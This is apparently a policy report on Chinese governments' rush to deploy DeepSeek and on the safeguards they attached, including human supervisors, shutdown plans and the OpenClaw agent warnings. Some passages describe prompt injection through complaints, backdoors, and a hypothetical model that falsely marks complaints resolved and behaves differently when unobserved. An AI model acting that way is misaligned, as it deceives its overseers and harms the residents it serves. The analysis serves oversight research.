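|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Launched the AI+ initiative |
| 17 May 2024 | Shanghai | Issued an AI+ plan for government services |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | Released R1 |
| 8 February 2025 | Longgang district | Installed R1 |
| 20 or 21 February 2025 | Zhengzhou's High-tech Zone | Installed R1 |
| 5 March 2025 | Li Qiang | Backed wide use of large models |
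| 10 March 2025 | Zhiding | Counted 72 governments with DeepSeek |
| 26 August 2025 | State Council | Released detailed opinions on AI+ |
| 10 October 2025 | CAC and the state planning agency | Told counties, in principle, not to set up their own models |

China's central government was interested in using AI for government work well before R1. In December 2023 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, completed a study of the subject, *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023). A month later the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for simpler procedures, less paperwork and lower costs in a guideline on government services, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council issues guideline to improve government services* (2024).

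Li launched AI+, also translated as "AI Plus", in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of the year's tasks. AI+ aimed to combine digital technology with the rest of the economy. *A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* points out that AI+ also aimed to modernise "social governance", the Party's term for keeping society stable and settling conflicts.

The Carnegie Endowment instead dates the announcement of AI+ to the Central Economic Work Conference in December 2024, but the earlier date must be right, because Shanghai's city government cited the initiative in May 2024, when it planned to have its online assistant resolve 80% of queries by the end of 2025. Local officials therefore had about ten months before R1's release to learn that AI+ was a national priority. But the initiative gave them little guidance on what to do. Even in mid-2025, the Carnegie Endowment described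 AI+ as "a policy meme", a rallying cry that made it easier to raise money and support but gave no ministry a specific job.

The March 2025 Government Work Report came too late to start the rush, since Li delivered it 25 days after Longgang installed R1. It also had less to do with government offices than some accounts suggest, including that of Thome, who read it as a signal to deploy DeepSeek across the country. Li promised to "support the extensive application of large-scale AI models" in a paragraph on the digital economy that also covered cars, phones, robots and factory equipment, but mentioned neither DeepSeek nor government offices. Chen Changsheng, who helped lead the drafting, explained the priorities as industry, farming and services, according to China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*. Li separately promised faster progress on "digital government", and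 his passage on public order covers gangs and telephone fraud without mentioning AI.

The August opinions were much more explicit. In them, the State Council (2025) asked every provincial government and central ministry to advance AI in government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. It wanted officials to identify what people needed, plan services before anyone asked, and handle paperwork with AI from start to finish. It also called for more AI in "public security early warning, and public security management", and for better "monitoring and early warning, regulatory enforcement, command and decision-making". The central government was clearly asking for AI to be used in policing, but it did so more than five months after Zhiding had counted 72 governments with DeepSeek.

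Provinces could also be slower than the cities and districts below them. Guangdong's provincial authorities issued their first list of AI+ uses, covering manufacturing, education, health care and safety, on 19 April 2025. By then, the districts of Longgang, Futian and Haizhu and the city governments of Shenzhen and Guangzhou had adopted DeepSeek.

Beijing may have sent less formal signals in February. Party leaders invited prominent AI developers to high-level meetings after R1's release, and Xi met business leaders on 17 February. Local officials could reasonably have concluded that Beijing favoured DeepSeek. But by 17 February, at least eight cities had announced that they were using it.

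The central government had not announced that it would adopt DeepSeek itself, but at least one central ministry was using AI. In March 2025 the Ministry of Emergency Management launched a model called Jiu'an, which a ministry official later described as the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters (Jiang, 2025, *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*). Jiu'an's exact role there is unclear, but the ministry was willing to use AI in work where mistakes can be fatal.

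### A week in Zhengzhou

Zhengzhou shows how quickly an instruction could lead a city to install DeepSeek without the central government's involvement. On Saturday 15 February 2025, the city's officials attended a lecture on DeepSeek by Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At that session, Party secretary An Wei told them to master such models.

On 19 February a team at Zhengzhou University got the full R1 model running at its supercomputing centre, according to the Zhengzhou Evening News. The next day, staff at a government service centre in the city's High-tech Zone used DeepSeek to help an entrepreneur register a company. The zone then announced that it had installed the full model and begun using "digital civil servants", and said it was the first district in the city to do so on a government system. The newspaper dated the installation to 20 February in one story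 and 21 February in another.

Either way, the zone finished the installation within a week of An's speech and almost two weeks before Li delivered his report. Its staff may have started before the speech, so the order of events doesn't prove that An caused the installation. But he is the most senior person known to have told them to use DeepSeek. This was local initiative from Beijing's perspective, but a clerk in the High-tech Zone probably took a call from the city's Party secretary as an order.

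Officials in the zone had economic reasons too. Niu Daole, one of its administrators, said the zone had computing power, sensor companies and many possible uses for AI, and that officials wanted to try building a regional AI centre that would lead to more commercial products. They promoted the zone as a model that other cities in the region could copy. Their plans already extended beyond paperwork to combining local video surveillance with sensor data to give earlier warning of public safety incidents.

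A company that sold such systems helped with the installation. Luo Ying, who works on AI products at the equipment maker H3C, said that people had talked about ChatGPT when it appeared, but that DeepSeek made them act. He said several groups of prospective customers approached the company every day, usually with the head of the organisation handling the matter personally. Luo had an interest in making demand sound strong, and his customers included businesses as well as governments. Still, his account fits what happened in Zhengzhou, where the city's top leaders pushed for adoption.

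Some people in the province were less enthusiastic. Zhao Xisan, an economist at the Henan Academy of Social Sciences, said that DeepSeek had given many industries "AI anxiety", and that not every organisation had the means or the need to develop its own system. He advised starting with valuable tasks where mistakes would do little harm. Wang Gang, who runs a local credit information company, said that connecting to the model was easy, but training it and finding and organising the data were hard. A zone could therefore announce an installation within days, before doing most of the work needed to make it useful.

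### Why local officials hurried

Saving labour was an obvious motive. In the 2025 Government Work Report, Li promised to keep strict control over the number of people on the public payroll, so an office with more work could not count on hiring more staff. Guangzhou said it had cut the average wait on its hotline by 43% after adding DeepSeek and other new technology, according to China Daily. But officials had wanted to save labour for years, and Futian had been using a language model since 2023. This motive explains their interest in AI better than it explains why so many of them installed it in the same few weeks.

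R1 made AI more affordable for local governments. The Carnegie Endowment argues that training a leading model in each province would make no economic sense, while a cheap open model lets local governments build their own applications at a fraction of the cost. Many of these governments were deep in debt, and some had struggled to pay salaries in the years before R1's release.

Suppliers made the decision easier. Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all added DeepSeek to their cloud services, according to Shenzhen Government Online, and other companies sold servers with the model already installed. An official at the data bureau of Henan, Zhengzhou's province, said the province was supporting local manufacturers of such machines. A government that bought one could both save its clerks some work and help a local industry.

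National pride probably contributed, though the evidence is mostly journalists' descriptions of the public mood. DeepSeek had more than 22 million daily users within 20 days of its launch, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, became a national hero, according to KVIA, an American television station. AsiaNews' *China embraces DeepSeek in public administration* attributes the adoption partly to a "national frenzy" over a model that seemed to give China an advantage over the United States. A preference for Chinese products can't fully explain the adoption, because Futian's older system was also Chinese. Unlike that system, DeepSeek was being talked about across the country, so installing it was an easy way for an official to look both modern and patriotic.

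This helps explain the competition to be first. The Zhengzhou zone could claim a "first" only if it moved before the city's other districts, and Shenzhen had made similar claims. A district deputy Party secretary in the north-western province of Shaanxi called DeepSeek a "new hoe" that would help those who used it well get ahead, and said that adopting AI was "not optional but mandatory". In the southern region of Guangxi, a county Party secretary ordered officials to download DeepSeek. *A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* cites February 2025 newspaper reports of both, from before Li's speech. According to Thome, Nanchang branded its programme "DeepSeek+Government affairs".

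Competition continued after Beijing set numerical targets. In August 2025 the State Council called for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027. Chongqing's government responded in December with a plan to pass 70% a year early, in 2026, and 80% in 2027. But Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), its plan for the rest of the decade, only matches the national target of over 90% by 2030. These targets cover far more than government software, and their meaning depends heavily on how officials count penetration, but they show local leaders promising more than Beijing had asked for.

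Higher-level Party bodies appoint local leaders, so a visible success can help an official's career. The Carnegie Endowment attributes part of the surge in projects to provincial authorities wanting to attract investment and demonstrate competence. It compares the surge to what followed China's 2017 national AI plan, when local governments and state companies also rushed to buy AI and show that they were serving the leadership's priorities. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that any official was promoted for installing DeepSeek.

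Incentives may also have favored quick adoption. An official who installed DeepSeek early could get publicity within days, while the harm from a poor system would appear slowly and fall partly on other people. In its August opinions, the State Council called for better systems for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications. If these systems protect officials as well as companies, they further reduce the blame officials face for failure.

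### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Economic growth is also part of their theory, because it leads Beijing to think the economy can withstand a crackdown. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
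|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth targets around 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Rebounded to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules, more attention to growth |
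| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Uncertain |

In the first three periods, confidence and the economy pushed policy in the same direction, so the theory gave a clear prediction. After DeepSeek released R1, renewed confidence should have led Beijing to tighten control, but the weak economy should have made it hesitate. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, which gave leaders another reason to welcome spending by local governments.

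Events fit both halves of this prediction. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's potential investors and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff, and some employees reportedly handed in their passports. In March 2025 regulators also adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. Yet during the same months Beijing encouraged more use of AI, and a year later the premier's next report called for faster adoption of AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026).

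A theory that allows for both tightening and loosening is hard to refute. A better test would be an economic recovery while Chinese AI remained strong, because the theory predicts that Beijing would then become clearly stricter. Singer and Sheehan themselves say an improving economy might make leaders feel better placed to impose controls.

The theory mostly concerns control over companies and speech, and government use of AI has not followed the same cycle. Chinese authorities deployed AI surveillance widely in the first period, when they felt behind, and encouraged local governments to use more AI in 2025, when they felt strong. Beijing can tightly control DeepSeek's engineers because it values their work and doesn't want rivals to get it, without being afraid of the model.

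Beijing eventually took back part of the decision from local governments. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning agency, required cities to follow their province's requirements, and counties and lower levels, in principle, to use the computing power and models of the government above them. Urban districts rank with counties, so under this rule Longgang would not normally have set up its own copy of R1. The guidelines mention waste and the security risks of scattered systems, and warn against digital formalism. This looks like the tightening the theory predicts, but it came 263 days after R1's release, and it concerned who should run the models more than whether governments should use them.

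### What the leadership's tolerance reveals

Local haste says almost nothing about Xi's own fears, so his government's response to it is better evidence.

The central government's silence on DeepSeek in the first few weeks is not very informative. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China took more than four months to publish draft rules, so there was little reason to expect a considered policy on DeepSeek by the end of February. Even the Carnegie Endowment's evidence that leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster is a Xinhua article from 6 March, after dozens of them had already adopted DeepSeek.

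The August opinions are harder to explain away. By then the leadership had had seven months to watch what local governments were doing, and Xi had warned the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. The leadership still chose to extend AI further into government and policing. That decision is strong evidence against the broad version of the restraint claim, that fear slows every government use of AI.

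Other explanations for the leaders' calm are less flattering. Their subordinates may have reported mostly good news. The leaders may also have been thinking about a different danger, the spread of forbidden speech. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Beijing came to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot that says something forbidden says it to one user, while a post can reach millions. A leader who judged DeepSeek this way could have approved it without asking whether an AI might escape his control.

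Beijing's approval of document assistants and hotlines is consistent with the narrow version of the claim, that fear slows only the use of systems with real power. The State Council's request for AI in "command and decision-making" is harder to reconcile with it, but the phrase is vague. It could cover a program that shows a police commander a map of recent incidents, or one that dispatches officers by itself.

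## Which safeguards came with DeepSeek, and against what

Officials put a fair number of safeguards around DeepSeek, mostly to prevent leaked secrets, wrong answers and forbidden content. Several of these would also help keep a model under control. But a district personnel office made the clearest promise to deal with loss of control itself, in a reply to a worried resident that apparently predates DeepSeek's R1 model.

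### Rules that were already in place

China's national rules for chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, seem not to have covered most office use, because they exempt services that are not open to the public. Article 17 requires providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In a law firm's article from March 2025, *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, Li Jiaying and Xu Rongyuan concluded that an organisation using a model purely internally did not, for the time being, need to file or register it.

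On this reading, a district did not have to file anything to give its staff a DeepSeek writing assistant, nor did a police force to let detectives summarise case files with DeepSeek. Li and Xu cite no official ruling about the police, so this is only probable. Laws on data security and personal information still applied.

The filing rule depended on who could use a service, regardless of the harm it might do. The official list of services that can sway opinion includes public accounts and mini-programs, which are small apps inside a larger one such as WeChat. The Yongchuan police's WeChat service may therefore have needed more paperwork than a tool for summarising the evidence against a suspect. The rule makes sense as protection against a chatbot that spreads forbidden ideas, but it does little to stop a model from misleading the police.

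Futian district issued its own rules for AI in government in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so they were not a response to that model. Global Times reported them together with the launch of the 70 "AI employees" in February 2025. The rules cover how departments buy and use AI systems, ethics, technical standards and safety management. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat, they treat an AI employee as only an auxiliary tool that cannot make decisions independently. Its output takes effect only when its "human guardian" confirms it. Gao Zeng, the Futian official, told Wang that this supervisor is accountable for everything the AI employee does.

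Futian's rule settles who is to blame for an error, such as a wrong sum in an arbitration award. Without it, the official could blame the software, and the supplier could blame the official. But holding the supervisor responsible may be unfair, because the supervisor did not choose the model and may be unable to detect a fault that the supplier built in.

Futian also considered what to do if a system got out of control. In an undated table, *意见征集的情况反馈表*, the district's human resources bureau replied to three public comments on draft rules for "robot employees", apparently an earlier version of the same rules. One resident worried about leaks and another about the quality of service. The third, a Mr Liu, wrote that robot employees might become uncontrollable and cause loss or injury, and asked the government to guard against this.

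The bureau marked Mr Liu's comment as accepted and listed three measures in the draft. Controls on algorithms and training would keep the systems within preset limits. Staff would detect abnormal behaviour and intervene. In an emergency, safety protocols could stop the service or switch it to a "safe mode".

This is direct evidence that a local government thought about loss of control before the rush, but not that fear slowed anyone down. A resident raised the worry, and the bureau responded by pointing to measures in its own draft. Futian then became one of DeepSeek's most enthusiastic adopters. The first measure was also hard to guarantee for R1. Futian gave the model some local training, but most of its behaviour came from training at DeepSeek, which the district did not control. In February 2025 Gao talked about supervisors, and Wang's article mentions no safe mode.

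### What cities did during the rush

The most common safeguard was to run DeepSeek on the government external network. This keeps data from the developer and makes the system harder for outsiders to attack. It might also help against loss of control, since a misbehaving model would have no direct route to the public internet. But the same network can connect it to government databases and office software, the systems officials would least want it to misuse.

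Shenzhen also tested its installation, which EyeShenzhen says was to ensure stability and reliability under heavy load. A function test might check that the model returns an answer when a clerk uploads a document, while a stress test would check that it still does when thousands of clerks do so at once. Shenzhen finished the deployment 21 days after R1's release, which left little time for more ambitious testing.

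A model can pass such tests and still invent a regulation, or misbehave once it has real power. The risk of misbehavior would become serious if officials later connected the model to software that could close complaints or issue fines, but still relied on the original tests.

### How safe R1 was

The first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese appeared in the same month as the rush. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the full R1 and another DeepSeek model, V3. The researchers worked for China Unicom, a state telecommunications company, and used questions based on the Chinese government's safety standard for generative AI.

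The evaluation had two parts. In the first, models answered multiple-choice questions about which statements or actions were risky. In the second, they received questions they should refuse, such as requests for help with discrimination. For comparison, the team used models from four Chinese families: Baichuan, ChatGLM, Qwen and Yi.

| What the models had to do | R1 | V3 | Best score of any model |
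|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise risky content, all categories | 71.41% | 84.17% | 91.13% |
| Recognise discrimination | 50.22% | 66.96% | 86.52% |
| Recognise violations of official values | 64.91% | 91.98% | 93.73% |
| Refuse risky questions, all categories | 67.60% | 59.83% | 77.71% |
| Refuse questions involving discrimination | 31.98% | 23.86% | 59.69% |
| Refuse questions that violate official values | 93.98% | 86.47% | 93.98% (R1) |

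R1 came ninth of twelve models at recognising risky content, behind Yi-6B, which scored 86% with about a hundredth as many parameters. R1's skill at mathematics and coding evidently did not carry over to this test.

On official values, R1 was the worst of all the models at recognising violations but the best at refusing to help with them. One of the paper's examples suggests a partial explanation for this apparent contradiction. The question was whether a man who posted "evidence" that Ren'ai Reef, in the South China Sea, belongs to the Philippines was inciting secession. R1 responded with a statement of China's sovereignty, which a Party official might have approved of, but did not answer yes or no. If the scoring counted such answers as mistakes, R1's low score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions.

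Zhang and colleagues also recorded harmful answers from R1 to 0% of the risky questions, but their definition of harm seems to have been narrow, since in another of their examples R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination through culture. They also cite a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. The two tests used different questions and different definitions of failure, so neither gives an overall rate of unsafe answers for R1.

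Discrimination was R1's clearest weakness, and a biased answer could affect how an official treats a job applicant or a resident with a complaint. But the test did not measure how often R1 made up facts when it summarised a document, which would be more relevant to Futian's arbitration awards. Nor did any of its five categories cover loss-of-control risks, such as a model deceiving its operators or pursuing its own aims.

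These results apply to the versions DeepSeek had released by early 2025. DeepSeek may have fixed some of the faults in later models, but an office running its own copy of R1 will still have them until that copy is replaced. A newer model is not necessarily safer in every way. R1, which came after V3, refused more risky questions but scored almost 13 percentage points lower at recognising risky content. Newer systems also do more than answer questions, so question-only tests are a poorer guide to their behaviour.

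### The July standard

*政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (Internet Society of China, 2025), a standard written specifically for AI models in government, appeared in July 2025. It sets out what such models and their suppliers should be able to do. Its drafters included CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent Cloud. Agencies can use it to set requirements for suppliers, and suppliers, including many of the companies that helped write it, can use it to assess themselves and their products.

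The standard calls for models that have completed filing under the 2023 Measures. It also calls for access controls, defences against tampering with training data, and full audit logs that record who made a request, which data the model used and any abnormal behaviour. It suggests guarding against false answers by connecting models to a database of reliable documents and checking their output by machine or by hand.

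One clause requires "hallucination control", which the Internet Society of China defines as using technical means to control and steer an AI system so that it operates as developers expect. The term normally means stopping a model from making things up, but this broader definition comes close to the problem of loss of control. The clause gives no method for doing this or for testing whether it has worked. The security chapter covers outside attackers, bad data and unsuitable content, and includes no test for a model that works against its operators.

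### What the October guidelines require

The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then issued national guidelines for government use of large models on 10 October 2025. The guidelines list 13 main uses in four areas: public services, social governance, office work and support for decisions. The agencies clearly wanted more use of AI and even encouraged departments to explore AI agents, but they attached many conditions.

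The condition most relevant to this report's question is that models should have a "supportive" role. Departments have to define a model's uses and limits. This fits assistive use, but the guidelines do not define "supportive" or list actions that always need a person's approval. A department could call a program supportive because it only recommends fines, or because it issues small fines and leaves large ones to officials.

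The rules on content review are stricter for services to the public and companies than for internal work. Departments must "strictly" enforce review when a model answers residents' questions or helps with paperwork, to prevent false answers and protect the government's credibility. The review can include human checks, automatic filters, or comparing several models' answers, so a department might comply without anyone reading each answer. Comparing models takes little effort, but it fails when they make the same mistake, for instance because they were all trained on the same outdated regulation.

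Departments must also display prominent warnings about a model's limitations and label its output. Labels can make a resident more careful about relying on a chatbot, but they are less useful once a clerk has copied the text into an official letter without the label.

Before a system goes into service, the department should test its algorithms, output, functions, settings, connected data and vulnerability to attack, and fix any problems. Afterwards it should monitor accuracy, response times, security and risks. It must keep logs, audit them regularly and prepare emergency plans. These requirements go well beyond the tests that EyeShenzhen describes. The guidelines set no pass mark, so a department that found its model wrong 10% of the time would have to decide for itself whether that was good enough.

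The guidelines require departments to detect and block two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a complaint might include a line telling the model to mark every other complaint from the same street as resolved. In a resource exhaustion attack, someone sends so many demanding requests that the system slows down or stops.

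Departments must also set rules for which questions a model should refuse, and must find and deal with illegal, harmful or "sensitive" material. The Cyberspace Administration of China wants them to draw on the news media's experience in reviewing content when they vet training data. Chinese news organisations are well qualified for this because they know what the Party permits, but they would be much less useful for detecting whether a model was deceptive.

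The secrecy rules are the firmest part of the document. Classified information must stay off the network, and departments must install "guardrails" to stop staff from entering secrets into unclassified models. Departments must also guard against harmless facts revealing sensitive information when combined. For example, a list of fuel deliveries, a road closure notice and a large canteen order might each be unremarkable, but a model with access to all three might reveal where an army unit was training.

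Counties were told to generally use the models of higher governments because of concerns about waste and scattered security. This also affects how easily a province can correct a dangerous fault or shut a model down. If a province had 100 counties and each ran its own copy, the provincial government would have to find and correct or shut down 100 systems. With one shared model it could act once, but the fault would affect all 100 counties until it did. Shutting down the shared model would also leave every county without the service, so officials might be reluctant to do it.

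### How binding the guidelines are, and whether they reach the police

The guidelines are, in their own words, a "basic reference" and contain no penalties. Many of their sentences are worded as obligations, but the rule for counties applies only "in principle". A compliance guide published 16 days later by the Beijing Lawyers Association (2025), *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南*, treats them as guiding opinions. The guidelines probably have the most force where they repeat rules that are already binding, such as those on secrecy. Local officials may also follow the rest because two powerful central agencies issued the guidelines, and because an official who ignored them would be easy to blame after an accident.

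The guidelines address government departments at all levels and make no exception for public security bureaus, so in principle they should apply to the police, though they do not mention them by name. They list "assisted law enforcement", in which a model helps officers record case data, find clues, write reports and look up similar cases, and then recommends how to handle the case. This may not refer mainly to the police, because in China officials who inspect markets or enforce environmental rules also do law enforcement.

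In practice, the guidelines may have the least effect on the most sensitive police work. Under the guidelines, provinces share models over the government external network, but police forces have their own network. The guidelines also leave classified systems to the national secrecy authority. A police chief might therefore accept that the guidelines cover a WeChat service for residents but doubt that they cover a system for tracking suspects.

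The rule on choosing models is also clearest for common tasks, such as answering questions and drafting documents, where mistakes usually matter least. For these, departments should use only filed models that have already proved themselves on the market. For specialised work, including law enforcement, they may train models on their own data and experts' knowledge. Such models may well be better at police work, but fewer people will have tried them. The guidelines also direct departments that provide AI services to comply with the 2023 Measures, including security assessment and filing. They don't specify whether a police force "provides" a service when only its own officers use it, so the exemption for internal use may still apply.

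The Beijing Lawyers Association's guide recommends somewhat more for high-risk uses such as public safety and automatic control, including protection that matches the level of risk. It also recommends a new security assessment after each major update and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Under the guide, departments and contractors should report dangers to national security or the public interest within 24 hours. But the guide is voluntary and mostly concerns contracts between agencies and suppliers.

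### The dangers behind the measures

Sorting the safeguards by the danger they address shows how little of this was about AI escaping control.

| Danger | Main measures | Would they also help against loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | Government external network, secrecy guardrails | Somewhat, by limiting outside connections |
| False answers | Content review, warnings, accuracy checks | Yes, if a person checks before anything takes effect |
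| Forbidden content | Filing, refusal rules, vetting of training data | Very little |
| Attack | Vulnerability tests, access controls, detection of hidden instructions | Yes, if an attacker causes the problem |
| Waste | Shared models, warnings against digital formalism | Somewhat, because there are fewer systems to shut down |
| Unclear responsibility | Futian's supervisors, assigned duties, logs | Yes, if supervisors can refuse or stop an action |
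| Loss of control | Futian's preset limits, checks for abnormal behaviour and safe mode | Yes, this was their stated purpose |

Some measures belong in more than one row. Logs, for example, help to catch an attacker as well as to decide who was responsible. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm, as the translator of the October guidelines points out. A department could therefore treat a runaway model as one of the "safety and security risks" in its emergency plan, though the guidelines contain no specific instruction to do so.

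The CAC probably knew about the danger of losing control of AI, since it had guided the 2024 safety framework that discussed it. The simplest explanation for the omission is that its officials regarded loss of control as a problem for more powerful systems. That fits the narrow version of the restraint claim and the view that document assistants hardly test that claim. Another possible explanation is that the people writing about distant dangers had little influence on those writing rules for offices.

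The existing measures could still help if a model started behaving strangely. Logs could help staff find out when the behavior began, and an emergency plan could list whom to call. Both would be useful whether officials were worried about a takeover or only about a wrong answer being reported on the evening news.

The safeguards lack a way to find out whether a model would misuse greater power. Suppose a hotline's operators let a model close complaints and tell it to reduce the number left open. The model could solve residents' problems, or it could mark unsolved complaints as solved. An ordinary accuracy test, in which the model sorts old complaints into categories, would not show which it would do. A better test would give the model a simulated hotline where cheating is easy, and compare how it behaves when it seems to be observed and when it does not.

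The closest measure in the Chinese documents is the Beijing Lawyers Association's recommendation that contractors regularly check models for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Both kinds of testing look for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. But a model could learn to cheat from its training without anyone planting that behaviour, and there might be no single phrase that triggers it.

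The October guidelines also don't list powers that a model must never have, and they don't require shutdown drills. An emergency plan may include a shutdown, but staff who have never carried one out may discover too late that other systems depend on the model. Futian's promise to stop a service in an emergency was more specific, but it also relied on someone noticing the emergency.

### How closely supervisors check

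A human supervisor who must confirm everything could make many of these gaps unimportant. If no document takes effect without approval, a malicious model can do little more than write bad drafts. Futian's supervisor also takes the blame for mistakes, and so has a personal reason to be careful. This may be the strongest safeguard that any of these governments adopted.

The value of supervisors' review depends on how well they check, and the evidence is indirect. Futian's figures for arbitration awards and complaint routing suggest that some checks were hurried at best. Its advertised 90% cut in review time also suggests this, though part of that saving may be harmless, since a program can correct margins and headings and leave officials free to read the substance.

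A simple example with partly invented numbers shows how hurried checking lets more errors through. Suppose a department produces 1,000 drafts a month and 50 of them contain an error, which is 5%, the upper limit of Futian's stated error rate. If a half-hour review catches 90% of the faulty drafts, five get through. If a three-minute review catches only half, 25 get through, even though a person has approved every one. The shorter reviews also save the department 450 hours of work a month, which its leaders will notice much sooner than the 20 additional errors.

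The order of work also matters. In Zhanhua, officials reach a view before they ask DeepSeek to criticise it. Similarly, the AI system at Shenzhen's intermediate court drafts a judgment from key facts the judge has confirmed and the outcome the judge has chosen. According to the Legislative Council Secretariat, judges must review, amend and decide at each stage, and the system flags doubtful points for them to rule on.

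Even at the court, it is unclear how well judges review the drafts. By March 2025 the system had helped write 160,000 documents, but the published figures do not include how many judges corrected. The same information is missing for Futian. A reasonable share of changed or rejected drafts would be good evidence that supervisors were reading them. A very low share could mean that the drafts were excellent or that nobody was reading them. To tell the difference, a department could insert a few deliberate errors and count how many its supervisors caught.

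Checking also becomes harder as the software takes over longer tasks. In March 2026 Futian applied its 2024 rules to a second generation of AI employees. *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (Chen, 2026) reports that staff had needed two weeks to a month to sort and analyse residents' requests in one area of public welfare and trace their causes. The new system does this after a single command, and a designated official is supposed to verify the results. To verify them fully, the official would have to repeat much of the work the system was meant to save.

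## Whether caution rose with autonomy and stakes

National authorities were warier of OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a computer, than they had been of DeepSeek. In March 2026, within days of Futian starting to use a version of it, some government agencies and state companies were told not to install it. This fits the narrow version of the restraint claim, that caution increases when systems act on their own or are involved in the use of force. But the warnings were mostly about hackers and leaks, and less than two months later Beijing was encouraging the use of agents in government approvals, courts and public safety.

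### What Futian's agents can do

A language model by itself only produces text. Agent software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, in which the model outputs a step and the software carries it out, then returns the result to the model for the next step. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, can clear a user's inbox or book a restaurant this way, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report. These tasks require very broad access. A Chinese university's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, lists running system commands, opening local files, calling outside services and installing extensions.

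Futian's 2025 assistants needed an official to upload files and click a button. The second generation, which the district launched on the weekend of 7 and 8 March 2026, uses a local adaptation of OpenClaw called DinTal Claw. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that when a health permit is changed, the agent downloads seven types of documents, reviews them and gives staff an opinion within minutes, while the manual check could take a full working day. When it analyses residents' complaints, it also suggests improvements by comparing what other large cities do.

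Chen credits the system with "autonomous decision-making", but in these examples it gives an opinion and a person decides. The phrase probably means that the agent decides how to do the work. It has no more authority than the 2025 systems that only made recommendations, but it takes many more steps before anyone checks its work.

Those steps make errors harder to find. If the agent had a 97% chance (an invented number) of reading each document correctly, it would read all seven correctly in about 81% of applications. An official who saw only the final opinion could not easily tell which applications contained a misread document.

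Xiao Yanghua, a professor at Fudan University and chief scientist of the company that developed the agents, said they had long-term memory, corrected themselves and improved with use. He presented this as a way to avoid repeated upgrades. Learning from use also means that an agent may gradually behave differently from the version staff first tested. If it records a required certificate as optional, it could repeat the mistake in every later application.

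Futian set two main limits. Its 2024 rules require a person to confirm the output, and the agents run inside the government external network, where Xiao said they use the existing cloud security. The network should keep the agents away from most malicious web pages, but permit documents still come from outside and could contain hidden instructions. A drafting assistant that followed those instructions would write a bad draft, while an agent might also open other applicants' files if it had permission. Xiao did not list the files and commands that are off limits to the agents, which would show more about what they can do than the network they run on.

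### The warnings about OpenClaw

On 10 March 2026, two days after Futian's launch weekend, the national computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw's default security was "extremely fragile", according to China Daily (2026). It feared that the program's broad access would let attackers take over the computer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers could also hide instructions in a web page to trick the agent into leaking information.

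Government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices in the same period. People who described the notices anonymously to Bloomberg said that some banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the office network. Others required prior approval, or told staff to report existing installations for checking and possible removal. One of them said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database also published guidelines and that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

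The notices gave security as the reason. Bloomberg's reporters connected this to OpenClaw's access to private data and its ability to communicate externally. They also mentioned "a loss of control over a potentially ground-breaking technology", comparing OpenClaw to internet companies such as Alibaba, which the Party had thought too powerful. The Party can lose control of a technology in this sense even if every copy does what its user wants.

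The university's notice describes something closer to the kind of loss of control that matters for the restraint claim. Under "hallucination and misoperation", it warns that OpenClaw may ignore or misunderstand an instruction and delete or send out emails, business data or passwords. Its description of the software closely follows the national alert, so the alert may have included this danger too. An agent that deletes a department's records has acted against its user's intentions, perhaps irreversibly. But the user can still switch it off, and the notice treats the problem as a malfunction, which it says is more common with small or old models.

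On 22 March the emergency response centre and an industry association released fuller safety guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Government offices were not among the groups named.

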